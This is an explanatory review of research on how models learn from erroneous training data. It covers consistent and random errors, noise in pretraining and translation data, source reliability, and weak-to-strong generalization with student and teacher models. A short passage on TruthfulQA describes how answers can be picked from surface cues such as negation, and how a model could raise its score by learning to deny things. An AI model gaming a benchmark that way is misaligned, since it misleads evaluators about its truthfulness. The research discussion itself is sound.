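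Mathematics is unusual in that every answer is clearly right or wrong. To test ordinary prose, Krestnikov altered the names, dates and numbers in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The random version replaced each one with another of the same type, so a paragraph about French history might mention a Japanese city. The coherent version made the same substitutions throughout the corpus, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", so the altered text was as consistent as the original. Krestnikov trained the models on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs, then had them compare 2,000 new pairs.

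Against coherent replacements, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not favour the original paragraphs. Against random replacements, it was about 70% at all four sizes. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that the preference for truth extends to real text, but the current version does not interpret it. A random replacement can be any of a great many names, so a model that merely copied frequencies would give each one a low probability and prefer the original in nearly every comparison. Its pair accuracy would approach 100%, above the observed 70%.

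Krestnikov tried to measure the aggregate share on paragraphs containing a single name, which had 2,764 possible replacements on average. A model trained only on unaltered Wikipedia should have scored near 100%, but it scored between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the small probabilities of the false names added up to far more than the probability of the true one. The measure doesn't work when the list of possible errors is that long. With coherent replacements, which involve just one false name, eight runs averaged 52.4%, but on only 25 usable problems. So the prose experiments support the finding about coherent errors but don't test the one about random errors.

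A test on web text has the same problem. Earlier versions described a model with about one billion parameters, trained on educational web pages with 8% contradictory mathematics mixed in. Pair accuracy was 77% against random errors and 47% against a coherent rule. The current version lists a similar run with 490 million parameters and labels its pair accuracies descriptive only.

### The compression idea

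Krestnikov designed these experiments to test a theory about why training would favour the truth. A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Recording an event with probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits, which is one bit at 50% and about 4.3 bits at 5%. The total over a text is the model's cross-entropy loss in other units, so training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress its corpus. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* also treats training as compression. It argues that real language models keep only the information that helps with their training task, but it does not test what they do with errors.

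The second ingredient is the minimum description length principle, which says that the best theory of some data is the one that gives the shortest total of the theory itself plus the data described with its help. For a corpus with a correct answer and a false one to every problem, the total has four parts:

- the correct theory
- the false theory
- a note for each solution saying which theory it follows
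- the solutions themselves, given their theories

A short set of arithmetic rules describes every correct solution. Random errors follow no rule, so each one has to be recorded separately, and the record grows with the corpus. A coherent false rule is about as short as the true one. On this account, a learner that compresses its data would favour the truth over random errors, but not over a coherent false rule. The idea is attractive because it matches the broad pattern in the results.

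But compression alone does not explain why a model would prefer the right answer, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the documents. If half of the documents give the right answer, the best probability for it is 50%, whether the other half contain one wrong answer or a hundred. The lowest possible loss rises from 0.69 with one wrong answer to 1.50 with five equally common ones, so the corpus is harder to compress, but a model cannot reduce that loss by giving the right answer a higher probability. A preference above 50% must come from the limits of real networks, which may learn a compact rule more easily than many exceptions.

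Krestnikov drew three predictions from the theory. The first, that the correct answer would outweigh random errors, held in the main corpus only at 86 million parameters. The second, that the truth and a coherent rule would receive similar weight, held everywhere except in the single-rule experiment. The third, that the preference for the correct answer would return gradually as the false system became longer to describe, failed.

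### Claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The third prediction led to the first version's most striking claim. Krestnikov gave the smallest model several false rules for each type of problem and chose one at random each time. Specifying which of two rules applies takes one bit per false solution, and specifying one of ten takes 3.3 bits, so adding rules should weaken the false system. Pair accuracy seemed to confirm this, jumping from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two, but the aggregate share shows no jump.

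| False rules per type of problem | Pair accuracy | Aggregate share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

With two false rules, a model that copies the frequencies in its training data assigns 50% probability to the correct answer and 25% to each false one. The correct answer therefore scores higher in every pairwise comparison, even though the model's beliefs have not changed. With ten false rules, the model gave the correct answer less weight than with one, although its pairwise accuracy was highest.

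In the current version, Krestnikov also withdraws the claim that preference rises in proportion to the length of the false description. He built four corpora whose false systems took more and more information to describe, starting from the single rule that gave the exceptional result. The correct answer's share did not grow with the length; at 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. In an earlier analysis that compressed the solutions with gzip, a standard file-compression program, pair accuracy tended to be higher in conditions where the false solutions compressed worse, but the rank correlation over nine conditions was 0.67, which just missed statistical significance. When he replaced pair accuracy with the aggregate share in the five conditions that varied the number of rules, the correlation changed sign to −0.90, although five points are too few to establish a reversal.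 He now offers compression as an interpretation of the remaining contrast between random and coherent errors, not as something the experiments measured.

Two descriptions of Krestnikov's paper still in circulation are based on earlier versions, and the figures they give are pair accuracies. One page lists the paper under its first title, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, and describes a "dramatic phase transition" when a second false rule appears. The OpenTrain website's summary repeats the rise in accuracy from 65% to 85% with model size and the claim that preference tracks compressibility.

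### How much weight the results can carry

Krestnikov lists no institutional affiliation, the work is a preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated it. But he published the code, the corpora and the results of individual runs, and the paper lists the claims that failed his own later tests. Readers can therefore check the revision in detail, which they cannot do for many larger studies. The corrections also went against his hypothesis, so he is unlikely to have chosen the new measure to get the result he wanted.

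The result about coherent rules has broader support than the result about random errors. It appears in mathematics and in Wikipedia text, at sizes from 3.5 to 474 million parameters, in two network designs and with two ways of splitting text into tokens. Its main weakness is the exception, where the models preferred the truth to the false rule for reasons the experiments don't identify. The result about random errors comes from one model size on the main corpus, three on the standard one, and the Qwen3 models on answers of equal length.

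Correct solutions may also have an advantage unrelated to the errors. In an exploratory experiment from an earlier version, models trained only on wrong solutions still gave the correct one a higher probability in 54% to 60% of pairs. Correct derivations may be more regular, with tidier numbers and signs. Such an advantage would apply equally to random and coherent errors, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it could account for part of a small preference such as 59%.

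The models were also small and trained almost entirely on one subject. Real language models are trained on far more text about many subjects, including mathematics and geography, and can sometimes check a claim against what they learned elsewhere. The experiments with added checks suggest that this may weaken a false rule, but they can't show whether it does so in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

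### Other controlled studies of contradictory text

*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) took a model already trained on ordinary text and continued its training on synthetic biographies of 2,000 people. For half of these people, two biographies disagreed about the person's university or employer. The researchers replaced the names of birthplaces, universities and companies with randomly generated words so the model could not rely on facts it already knew. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same biographies after removing one of each contradictory pair.

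They repeated this with 2,000 passages built from DynamicQA, a collection of facts that are fixed, change over time or are in dispute, and gave 1,000 of the passages a contradictory version. They wanted to study how the network holds two conflicting memories, so the experiment does not compare random errors with a shared rule. But it does include arbitrary facts, which Krestnikov's design lacks. No rule determines a person's university, so the true version is no shorter to describe than the false one, and the compression argument would give neither an advantage.

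Wording can also affect which of two equally common versions a model favours. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found that language models trained on conflicting information tend to favour the version in the more formal and polished text. He used the same format for correct and false solutions to keep this preference from affecting his results, but on the web a carefully edited false claim might benefit from it.

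How errors are grouped within documents matters too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appeared with other true statements and false statements with other false ones. If a document begins with a false statement, the next is more likely to be false as well, so a model that recognizes the first as false can predict the second better and lower its loss. The model learned to represent true and false statements differently, and the researchers report evidence of the same pattern in pretrained language models.

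In that setting, correlation between errors helps the model, because when false statements cluster in certain documents, the model can learn which documents are unreliable. Krestnikov's corpora contained no such signal, because the wrong solutions had the same format as the right ones and no author or source information distinguished them. People's writing often contains one, since readers and models can pick up signs of who wrote a text and how careful they were.

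## How independent the errors in human text are

A corpus written by millions of authors protects a model from their mistakes only if the authors make different ones. Typos and garbled web pages nearly meet this condition, but popular misconceptions and copied articles repeat the same errors across many documents.

### Random noise in pretraining text

Peng and Jin (2026), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019 on about nine billion tokens of web text. At random places, they replaced the token the model had to predict with one drawn from the whole vocabulary and left the preceding text intact. With half of the targets replaced, the loss on clean test text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. That run included as much clean text as before, and training converged only with batches twelve times the usual size. When they kept the total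 amount of training fixed, so that noise displaced clean text, the loss reached 3.65.

They call this increase modest, and most of it follows from arithmetic. If a share ε of the targets is random, a model that matches the frequencies in its data gives each true token 1−ε times its former probability, which adds −ln(1−ε) to the loss. The table compares that prediction with the fixed-length runs.

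| Targets replaced at random | Loss on clean text | Loss expected from lower confidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| 9% | 2.98 | 2.96 |
| 23% | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 33% | 3.35 | 3.27 |
| 50% | 3.65 | 3.56 |

The small gap between the columns is the harm the noise did beyond lowering the model's confidence. This suggests that the model still ranked the possible next tokens in much the same order, as in Case A. But sampling from the model at a normal temperature would produce a random token about half the time.

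Peng and Jin also measured how far the gradients cancel in one layer of an untrained GPT-2. The gradients of two clean examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.001 for two corrupted examples. In a batch of eight with half the targets corrupted, the sum of the clean gradients was 3.8 times as long as the sum of the corrupted ones. The clean gradients are likely to be less aligned later in training, because nearly every clean example probably pushes an untrained model towards the same common words.

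Noise does even less damage when it is in separate documents. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, imitated the gibberish that crawlers collect from broken web pages by adding sequences of random tokens to GPT-2's training text. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. If the same noise had replaced tokens inside good text, the formula above would predict increases of about 1.8% and 8%. A page of gibberish is recognizable after a few tokens, so a model can learn to expect more gibberish there without changing its other predictions. The paper's proof similarly assumes that no opening of a noisy sequence could also be the opening of a clean one.

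They then trained small classifiers on the models' features for four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% noise. When they drew the noise from a narrow band of the vocabulary instead, average accuracy fell to 69.8% with one type of classifier and did not fall with the other. The loss on clean text was lower with this concentrated noise than with uniform noise, so the loss does not fully measure the damage.

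### Copies and mismatches in translation data

Translation data make it possible to compare scattered and repeated errors directly within one task. In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) added different kinds of bad sentence pairs to a clean corpus and trained systems to translate German into English. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

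Shuffling one side of the corpus produced the misaligned pairs, in which each German sentence was matched with an unrelated English one. Copying the German sentence in place of the English one produced the untranslated pairs. Both kinds of pair are entirely wrong, but every untranslated pair follows the same simple rule, which is to copy the German, while no rule connects the two halves of a misaligned pair.

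| Bad pairs added, relative to the clean corpus | BLEU with misaligned pairs | BLEU with untranslated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 5% | 26.5 | 17.6 |
| 10% | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| 20% | 26.3 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 25.3 | 3.2 |

With 20% untranslated pairs, the system returned 60% of the test sentences in German, unchanged. When Khayrallah and Koehn copied English sentences to the German side instead, even adding as many copies as there were clean pairs lowered the score by only 0.3 points. The system could have learned to copy English, but the test would not have shown it because all the test sentences were German.

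The collapse at 5% is surprising, because the tipping point for a single wrong answer was one half in the classifier experiments. A likely reason is that a sentence has many acceptable translations, and the probability is split among them. Suppose the system gives the best next word a probability of 80% on average. The best 20-word translation then has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Once the system has begun to copy the source sentence, each further word is nearly certain, so the whole copy has a probability close to the copies' share of the data, about 4.8%. The copy is therefore the most probable output, even though 95% of the training pairs are correct.

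Translation systems can find the copy because they usually look for the most probable whole sentence with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once. This fits a finding by Ott and colleagues, cited by Khayrallah and Koehn, that copied training sentences do more harm when the beam is wider. Khayrallah and Koehn suspect overfitting, because the systems improved early in training and then got worse. On either explanation, a repeated error in free text can dominate the output well before it reaches a majority.

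Scattered errors such as misalignment were far more common in real data than untranslated pairs. In a sample of 200 sentence pairs from a raw web crawl, Khayrallah and Koehn judged 41% misaligned and 4% untranslated. Adding as much of this crawl as there was clean text lowered the translation score by 9.9 points, and adding 5% untranslated pairs alone lowered it by 9.6. The few untranslated pairs in the crawl may therefore have caused most of the loss, although the 4% is based on only eight pairs and the crawl had other faults.

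These were recurrent networks, which the transformer has since replaced. The copies lowered the score of an older statistical method by at most 2.9 points, so the size of the effect depends on the type of model. The same pattern appears in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which compared noise with unique or repeated sentences on the source and translation sides. Noise had little effect on test scores except when many different source sentences shared one translation.

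### Misconceptions that many people share

Authors who have never read each other can hold the same false belief. TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, tests whether language models repeat such beliefs, such as the idea that blood type influences personality. Its first version had 817 questions in 38 categories. Larger models of that period, such as GPT-3, scored worse than smaller ones. TruthfulQA attributes this to larger models being better at reproducing the errors in their training text, which is what Case B predicts for a model that fits its data well.

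That trend has ended. *New improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, published by the benchmark's creators in 2025, reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, probably comes close to a human baseline. Part of the improvement comes from post-training, which often targets truthfulness. Base models now also seem to improve with size, but they score well below chat models of similar general ability. The misconceptions are still in the pretraining corpus, but a comparatively small amount of post-training changes which answer a model gives.

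Researchers dispute how well these scores measure truthfulness. The original multiple-choice version offered one correct answer and four or five false ones, several of which often paraphrased each other, so a model could find the correct answer by picking the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question. The benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers two answers. They also argue that models had not exploited the flaw much, because nearly all of them scored higher on the new version than on the old. The higher scores are weak evidence for this, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and 20% or less with five or six.

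The new version has its own clues to the correct answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The top score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, though that figure measures something different. The top model also had only 8 billion parameters, so the strongest models were probably absent. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a test in which a small language model, trained to choose between the answers without the question, reached 83%.

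Negation was the strongest clue, and it is partly legitimate because the true answer to a question that presupposes a popular myth often begins with "no". But a model could raise its score by learning to deny things. After Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the six features, the classifier did barely better than chance on the remaining 476 of 790.

TruthfulQA's questions were chosen because many people get them wrong, so it also can't show how common shared errors are. It does show that models can learn such errors, and its history suggests that developers can train many of them away once they know which to look for.

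### Copied text

Errors that spread by copying are not independent. If the 600 wrong documents in Case B all reproduce one article, their effective sample size is one, and removing the duplicates changes the count from 400 right and 600 wrong to 400 right and one wrong. This works for exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to detect, as are articles whose authors took only the date from another article.

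Namjoo and colleagues describe two benchmarks that share a flaw. HaluEval QA pairs accurate answers, which average 2.3 words, with invented ones, which average 11.2. A later benchmark, HaluBench, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples word for word from HaluEval QA. On those examples, a classifier that saw only the answers' surface features ranked a correct answer above a false one about 97% of the time. A developer who tested a model on both benchmarks would count the same flaw twice and might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

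Copying can also spread correct answers. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online and reports that such exposure tends to inflate accuracy. A model trained on a list of popular myths and their corrections may answer the questions correctly without being better at judging unfamiliar claims.

Repeated text can make a model worse even when the text is true. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of their training data 100 times, so that it made up about a tenth of the training text. A model with 800 million parameters then performed like one with 400 million. They suspect that memorizing the repeated passages used up much of the model's capacity.

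### Facts with few documents

Independent errors cancel only when enough documents cover the same question. In the earlier example of eleven independent sources that each err 30% of the time, the majority was wrong only about 8% of the time. With three such sources, the majority would be wrong about 22% of the time. A model that has only one such document is wrong 30% of the time. When that document is wrong, its error has the same effect as a systematic one, even if it is independent of every other error in the corpus, because no other text on that question contradicts it.

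Many facts are in this position. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) counted how many pretraining documents mentioned the people or things in a question and its answer. Accuracy rose steeply with the count. Larger models did better on rare facts but were still far from reliable. This result, like Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays that appear only once, concerns facts that the model fails to learn. A wrong document adds a separate risk, since a model that does learn the fact learns it wrongly.

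More text helps less than one might expect. A larger crawl finds more documents about well-known people, but it also reaches obscure people for the first time, so some facts always appear on only one page. When several pages mention an obscure person, they often rely on the same obituary or local newspaper, so three or four pages may provide no more evidence than one.

### How a model can separate authors

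Because a language model conditions on the preceding text, it can give one answer in a textbook and another on a fan forum. Suppose that in Case B the 400 correct documents are textbooks and the 600 wrong ones are forum posts. For a question without a clear setting, a model that fits this corpus weighs the two kinds of source:

*P*(right | question) = Σₛ *P*(source *s* | question) · *P*(right | source *s*)

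If the question's wording is equally common in textbooks and forum posts, the right answer gets 40% of the probability. If the wording is three times as common in textbooks, the weights are 1,200 to 600, and the right answer gets 67%. The most probable answer is now correct, even though 60% of the documents are still wrong.

When Khayrallah and Koehn added as many German–French pairs as there were German–English ones, half of the training translations were in French, but only 6.7% of the system's output was. They attribute this to subject matter, because the French pairs came from a different kind of text and the test sentences resembled the English pairs. The untranslated copies, which did so much harm at 5%, were made from the clean corpus itself, and nothing in the German sentences distinguished them from correctly translated ones.

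In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose that models learn groups of authors, which they call personas, as well as individual authors. Reliable authors tend to share a style and agree on many facts, so a model can recognize that an author belongs to this group and apply the persona to a topic on which it has never read that author.

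Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-trained model, with TruthfulQA questions. Fine-tuning on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not help, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain, but they acknowledge that a habit of answering "no" might. On a second set of misconceptions with a different origin, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, although fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31%.

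Joshi and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly in a small artificial experiment. They trained a four-layer transformer on equations, each preceded by a symbol for its author. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each main author was truthful about different operators. Further authors appeared in training with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested what the model would write for them on the fourth.

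A model trained on data with a consistently truthful group gave true results for a new author who had been truthful so far and false results for one who had not. A model trained without such a group tended to give false results even for the most truthful new author. Just before the first model wrote an answer, a simple classifier could recover the true result from its internal state with at least 92% accuracy and the false result with at least 79%, whoever the equation's author was. The model had apparently computed both results and then chosen one according to the author. If larger models work similarly, an error confined to one group of authors would not necessarily replace the right answer, and a little later training could change which of the two the model gives. But in this experiment the author's symbol was always visible, and both results were equally easy to compute.

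Models also favour formal text when many sources conflict. In one experiment in Li and colleagues' *Formality is Favored* (2024), models were trained on descriptions of the same characters in ten styles, each giving different facts. The models preferred the versions in formal styles, such as those of textbooks and newspapers. This preference protects a model from errors only to the extent that formal writing is more accurate.

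Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record affects how a model learns new claims. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on questions and answers about those people, along with statements linking an alias to a person, such as Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, the first used only for statements that agreed with the questions and answers and the second only for statements that didn't.

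The model was then trained on statements about new aliases, with no questions to check them against. Afterwards it answered more questions correctly about the aliases introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs, and it grew with the size of the model. However, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and this result remains unexplained.

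In another version, the tags were mostly but not always accurate. When the reliable tag was right often enough, the model learned false statements with that tag more readily than true statements with the other tag. A model thus learns a source's occasional mistakes more easily when the source is usually right. An error in an encyclopaedia that other authors trust and copy could have more influence on a model both because it is repeated and because the encyclopaedia has a good reputation.

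## When a student model corrects its teacher's errors and when it copies them

When one model supplies all the labels for another, the student has no other source to compare them against. If the teacher consistently mislabels a certain kind of input, the learning theory above suggests that the student will make the same mistakes. Yet students are often more accurate than their teachers, because they have knowledge from their own pretraining and because some of the teacher's mistakes are hard to reproduce.

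### Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect at OpenAI to prepare for a future problem, in which people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They let a small model play the part of the people and a large one the part of the future model. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, which sets a ceiling on what the student could achieve. Their main measure is

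performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The share of the performance gap that a student recovers is 0% if it does no better than its teacher and 100% if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In one test, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that labeled 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student, a linear classifier on the features of a newer network, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. It therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 41.5% of the gap.

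Most of the experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 text-classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their teachers were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%.

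### More training can mean more copying

More data helps a student overcome independent errors, but it can also help the student learn its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited data should imitate its teacher perfectly, which would reduce the recovered gap to zero. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data, so it was learning to predict the teacher's mistakes on new examples rather than memorizing individual labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the recovered gap by about 15 percentage points on the text tasks, but finding the peak required the correct answers.

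Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may struggle to fit a smaller model's errors when data is limited.

Adding a "confidence loss" to training reduced the copying. This extra term rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction even when the teacher's label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the text tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

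### Equally accurate teachers with different errors

A simulatable error is a teacher's mistake that the student can predict from the input. To test how much this matters, Burns and colleagues built artificial teachers for a set of science questions. A medium-sized language model turned each question into a list of features, and the teachers and students were all linear classifiers on those features. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly by ignoring the extra ones. Each teacher learned from 10,000 questions with correct labels, then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

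| Teacher's errors | Source of the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | A classifier that uses some of the student's features | Little better than the teacher |
| Random | Correct labels, flipped at random until they are only as accurate as the classifier's | Much more accurate than its labels |
| Mixed | A classifier that uses 300 features, with random flips added | About as accurate as the classifier without the flips |

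In the mixed case, the student filtered out the random flips but kept the classifier's own errors. Even when all the errors were simulatable, the student copied them imperfectly, probably because it had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights. More data should widen the difference between the first two rows, because the student approaches the accuracy it would have had with correct labels when the errors are random flips, and its teacher's accuracy when they are simulatable.

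In a second experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on real text tasks. They started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real teacher had got wrong. Depending on the version, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest ones, those on which the ceiling model was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently right. The recovered gap varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate. Errors on the longest examples follow a rule that is easy to learn, and students began copying them much sooner than they copied a real teacher's errors. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

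They then made copying trivial by adding to each question a sentence that stated the teacher's answer. Students recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, students recovered 4.6%, compared with about 80% on the original tasks.

Scrambling some of a teacher's labels doesn't necessarily make the student more accurate. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the labels of real teachers, students imitated the teachers less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate. Random flips hide some of the systematic errors for a while, but they also add new errors.

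Burns and colleagues worry that their main results are too optimistic about human supervision. Future models will be trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. Human mistakes could therefore be easier for them to simulate than a small model's mistakes were for GPT-4. The pretraining text may also have contained questions much like the test tasks, written and answered by people, which would have made the right answers easier to recover. This second concern applies less to the ImageNet result, because the newer network learned its features without labels.

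### Errors that are costly to copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a student corrects its teacher. Roughly, the student must be unable to fit a wrong label without also making mistakes on similar examples that have correct labels.

Suppose the teacher labels 80 of 100 favourable film reviews "positive" and the other 20 "negative". A line connects any two reviews that paraphrase each other, and we assume that the student always gives connected reviews the same label. The lines might connect the reviews in either of two ways.

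- **Mixed groups.** The reviews form 20 groups of five, each with one wrong label. To copy a wrong label, the student would have to call all five reviews negative, which contradicts four labels in order to match one. The student that best fits the labels calls every review positive. It disagrees with the teacher on 20 reviews and is right about all 100.
- **Separate groups.** The 20 mislabeled reviews form four groups of their own. The student can match every label by calling those four groups negative, and it ends up with all 20 of the teacher's errors.

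Lang and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity called expansion. The expansion condition applies to any large enough set of correctly labeled reviews on which some possible student is right and treats paraphrases alike. If the set contains a share *s* of all the correctly labeled reviews, more than a share *c*·*s* of the mislabeled reviews must have a line to it. In the mixed groups, any half of the groups contains half of the correct labels and half of the wrong ones, so the condition holds for any *c* below 1. In the separate groups, no line joins a correct label to a wrong one, so *c* is 0.

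Let α be the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half. If the student treats all paraphrases alike and doesn't disagree with the teacher too often, its error rate is at most

disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

For the mixed groups, with *c* close to 1, the bound is about 20% − 10% = 10%, half the teacher's error rate. This is loose, since the student's actual error rate is zero. For the separate groups, the bound is 0% + 20% = 20%, the same as the teacher's error rate. The full theorem adds a term for inputs that the student labels differently when they are paraphrased.

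This resembles the vote among similar pictures in the classifier experiments, but here the student's pretraining largely determines which inputs count as similar. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a very crude teacher. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly by putting all its weight on those two words. Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on IMDb reviews, using features from a pretrained sentence model, and it could not fit the rule exactly.

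| Reviews that the teacher labeled | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error rate | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion (*c*) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error rate, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

As expected from the measured expansion, the student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. On reviews the teacher had left unlabeled, the student was wrong 16% of the time for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. But this is one small test, and Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion with a heuristic that may have missed the worst sets of reviews.

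### Errors that the student cannot represent

A student can also lose a teacher's error because no version of the student could express it. Suppose a student predicts house prices from floor area and can only draw a straight line. Its teacher's errors have two parts. One is a tilt, such as a tendency to overprice larger houses, which a straight line can follow. The other is a wiggle, meaning everything that a straight line can't follow. If the student fits its line to plenty of the teacher's prices by least squares, it inherits all of the tilt and none of the wiggle. It also has an error of its own, because true prices don't lie on a straight line either. Call this the floor. In squared errors,

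teacher's error = tilt + wiggle

student's error = tilt + floor

The student therefore beats its teacher whenever the wiggle is larger than the floor. Li and Cai (*Accuracy Is Not Value*, 2026) prove the general version for squared loss and students that combine a fixed set of features. The first two rows below are their example, and the third applies the same formula to a more accurate teacher. The floor is 2 in every row.

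| Teacher | Tilt | Wiggle | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wiggle | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mostly tilt | 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Only tilt | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Even if the wiggle were fixed, so that the teacher gave the same wrong price for the same house every time, this student wouldn't copy the error, because it can't fit curves. A student that could fit curves would copy some of it. Whether an error is simulatable therefore depends on the student as well as the teacher. Similarly, Krestnikov's fixed but unpredictable wrong answers acted as random noise for his models.

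If true prices did lie on a straight line, the floor would be zero and the student's gain would equal the wiggle. The wiggle would also be the squared distance between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so the student would improve on its teacher by exactly as much as the two disagreed. Li and Cai credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024). Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the link between gain and disagreement to other losses. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumption that a mixture of two possible students is also a possible student. Their analysis also suggests that a student trained with cross-entropy gains more when its predictions are more confident, which fits the success of the confidence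 loss. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its teacher by at least their disagreement, but warns against training for too long on the teacher's labels.

Without such assumptions, a student's disagreement with its teacher is not a sign of improvement. In the "mostly tilt" row, the student disagrees with its teacher and is less accurate. With the film reviews, the student disagreed with the teacher on 29% of the positive reviews in its worst run and still did no better.

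Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study other ways a student can outperform its teacher in simple models. A student with a stronger penalty on large weights can correct some of its teacher's overfitting, and a penalty better suited to the task can also help. In a third case, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its own broader pretraining.

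### Can a less accurate teacher be the better one?

In the table of house-price teachers, the teacher with an error of 5 that is mostly wiggle produces a better student than the teacher with an error of 3. A developer who picks the most accurate teacher can therefore choose the wrong one. In simulations by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and the quality of its student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often the most accurate teacher is the wrong choice with real models.

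In most of the experiments by Burns and colleagues, the competing labels were equally accurate, and random errors produced much better students than errors the student could simulate. By extrapolation, a teacher with random errors should produce a better student than one with simulatable errors, even if it makes slightly more errors overall. The mixed case compares labels of different accuracy. Adding random flips to the 300-feature classifier's labels made them less accurate, but the student still ended up about as accurate as the classifier itself. Students of similar classifiers without added flips did little better than their teachers, so the less accurate labels were roughly as useful as the more accurate ones.

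In Khayrallah and Koehn's translation experiments, a large number of misaligned sentence pairs did far less harm than a few untranslated ones, so the less accurate data clearly gave better results. However, the experiments involved no teacher model.

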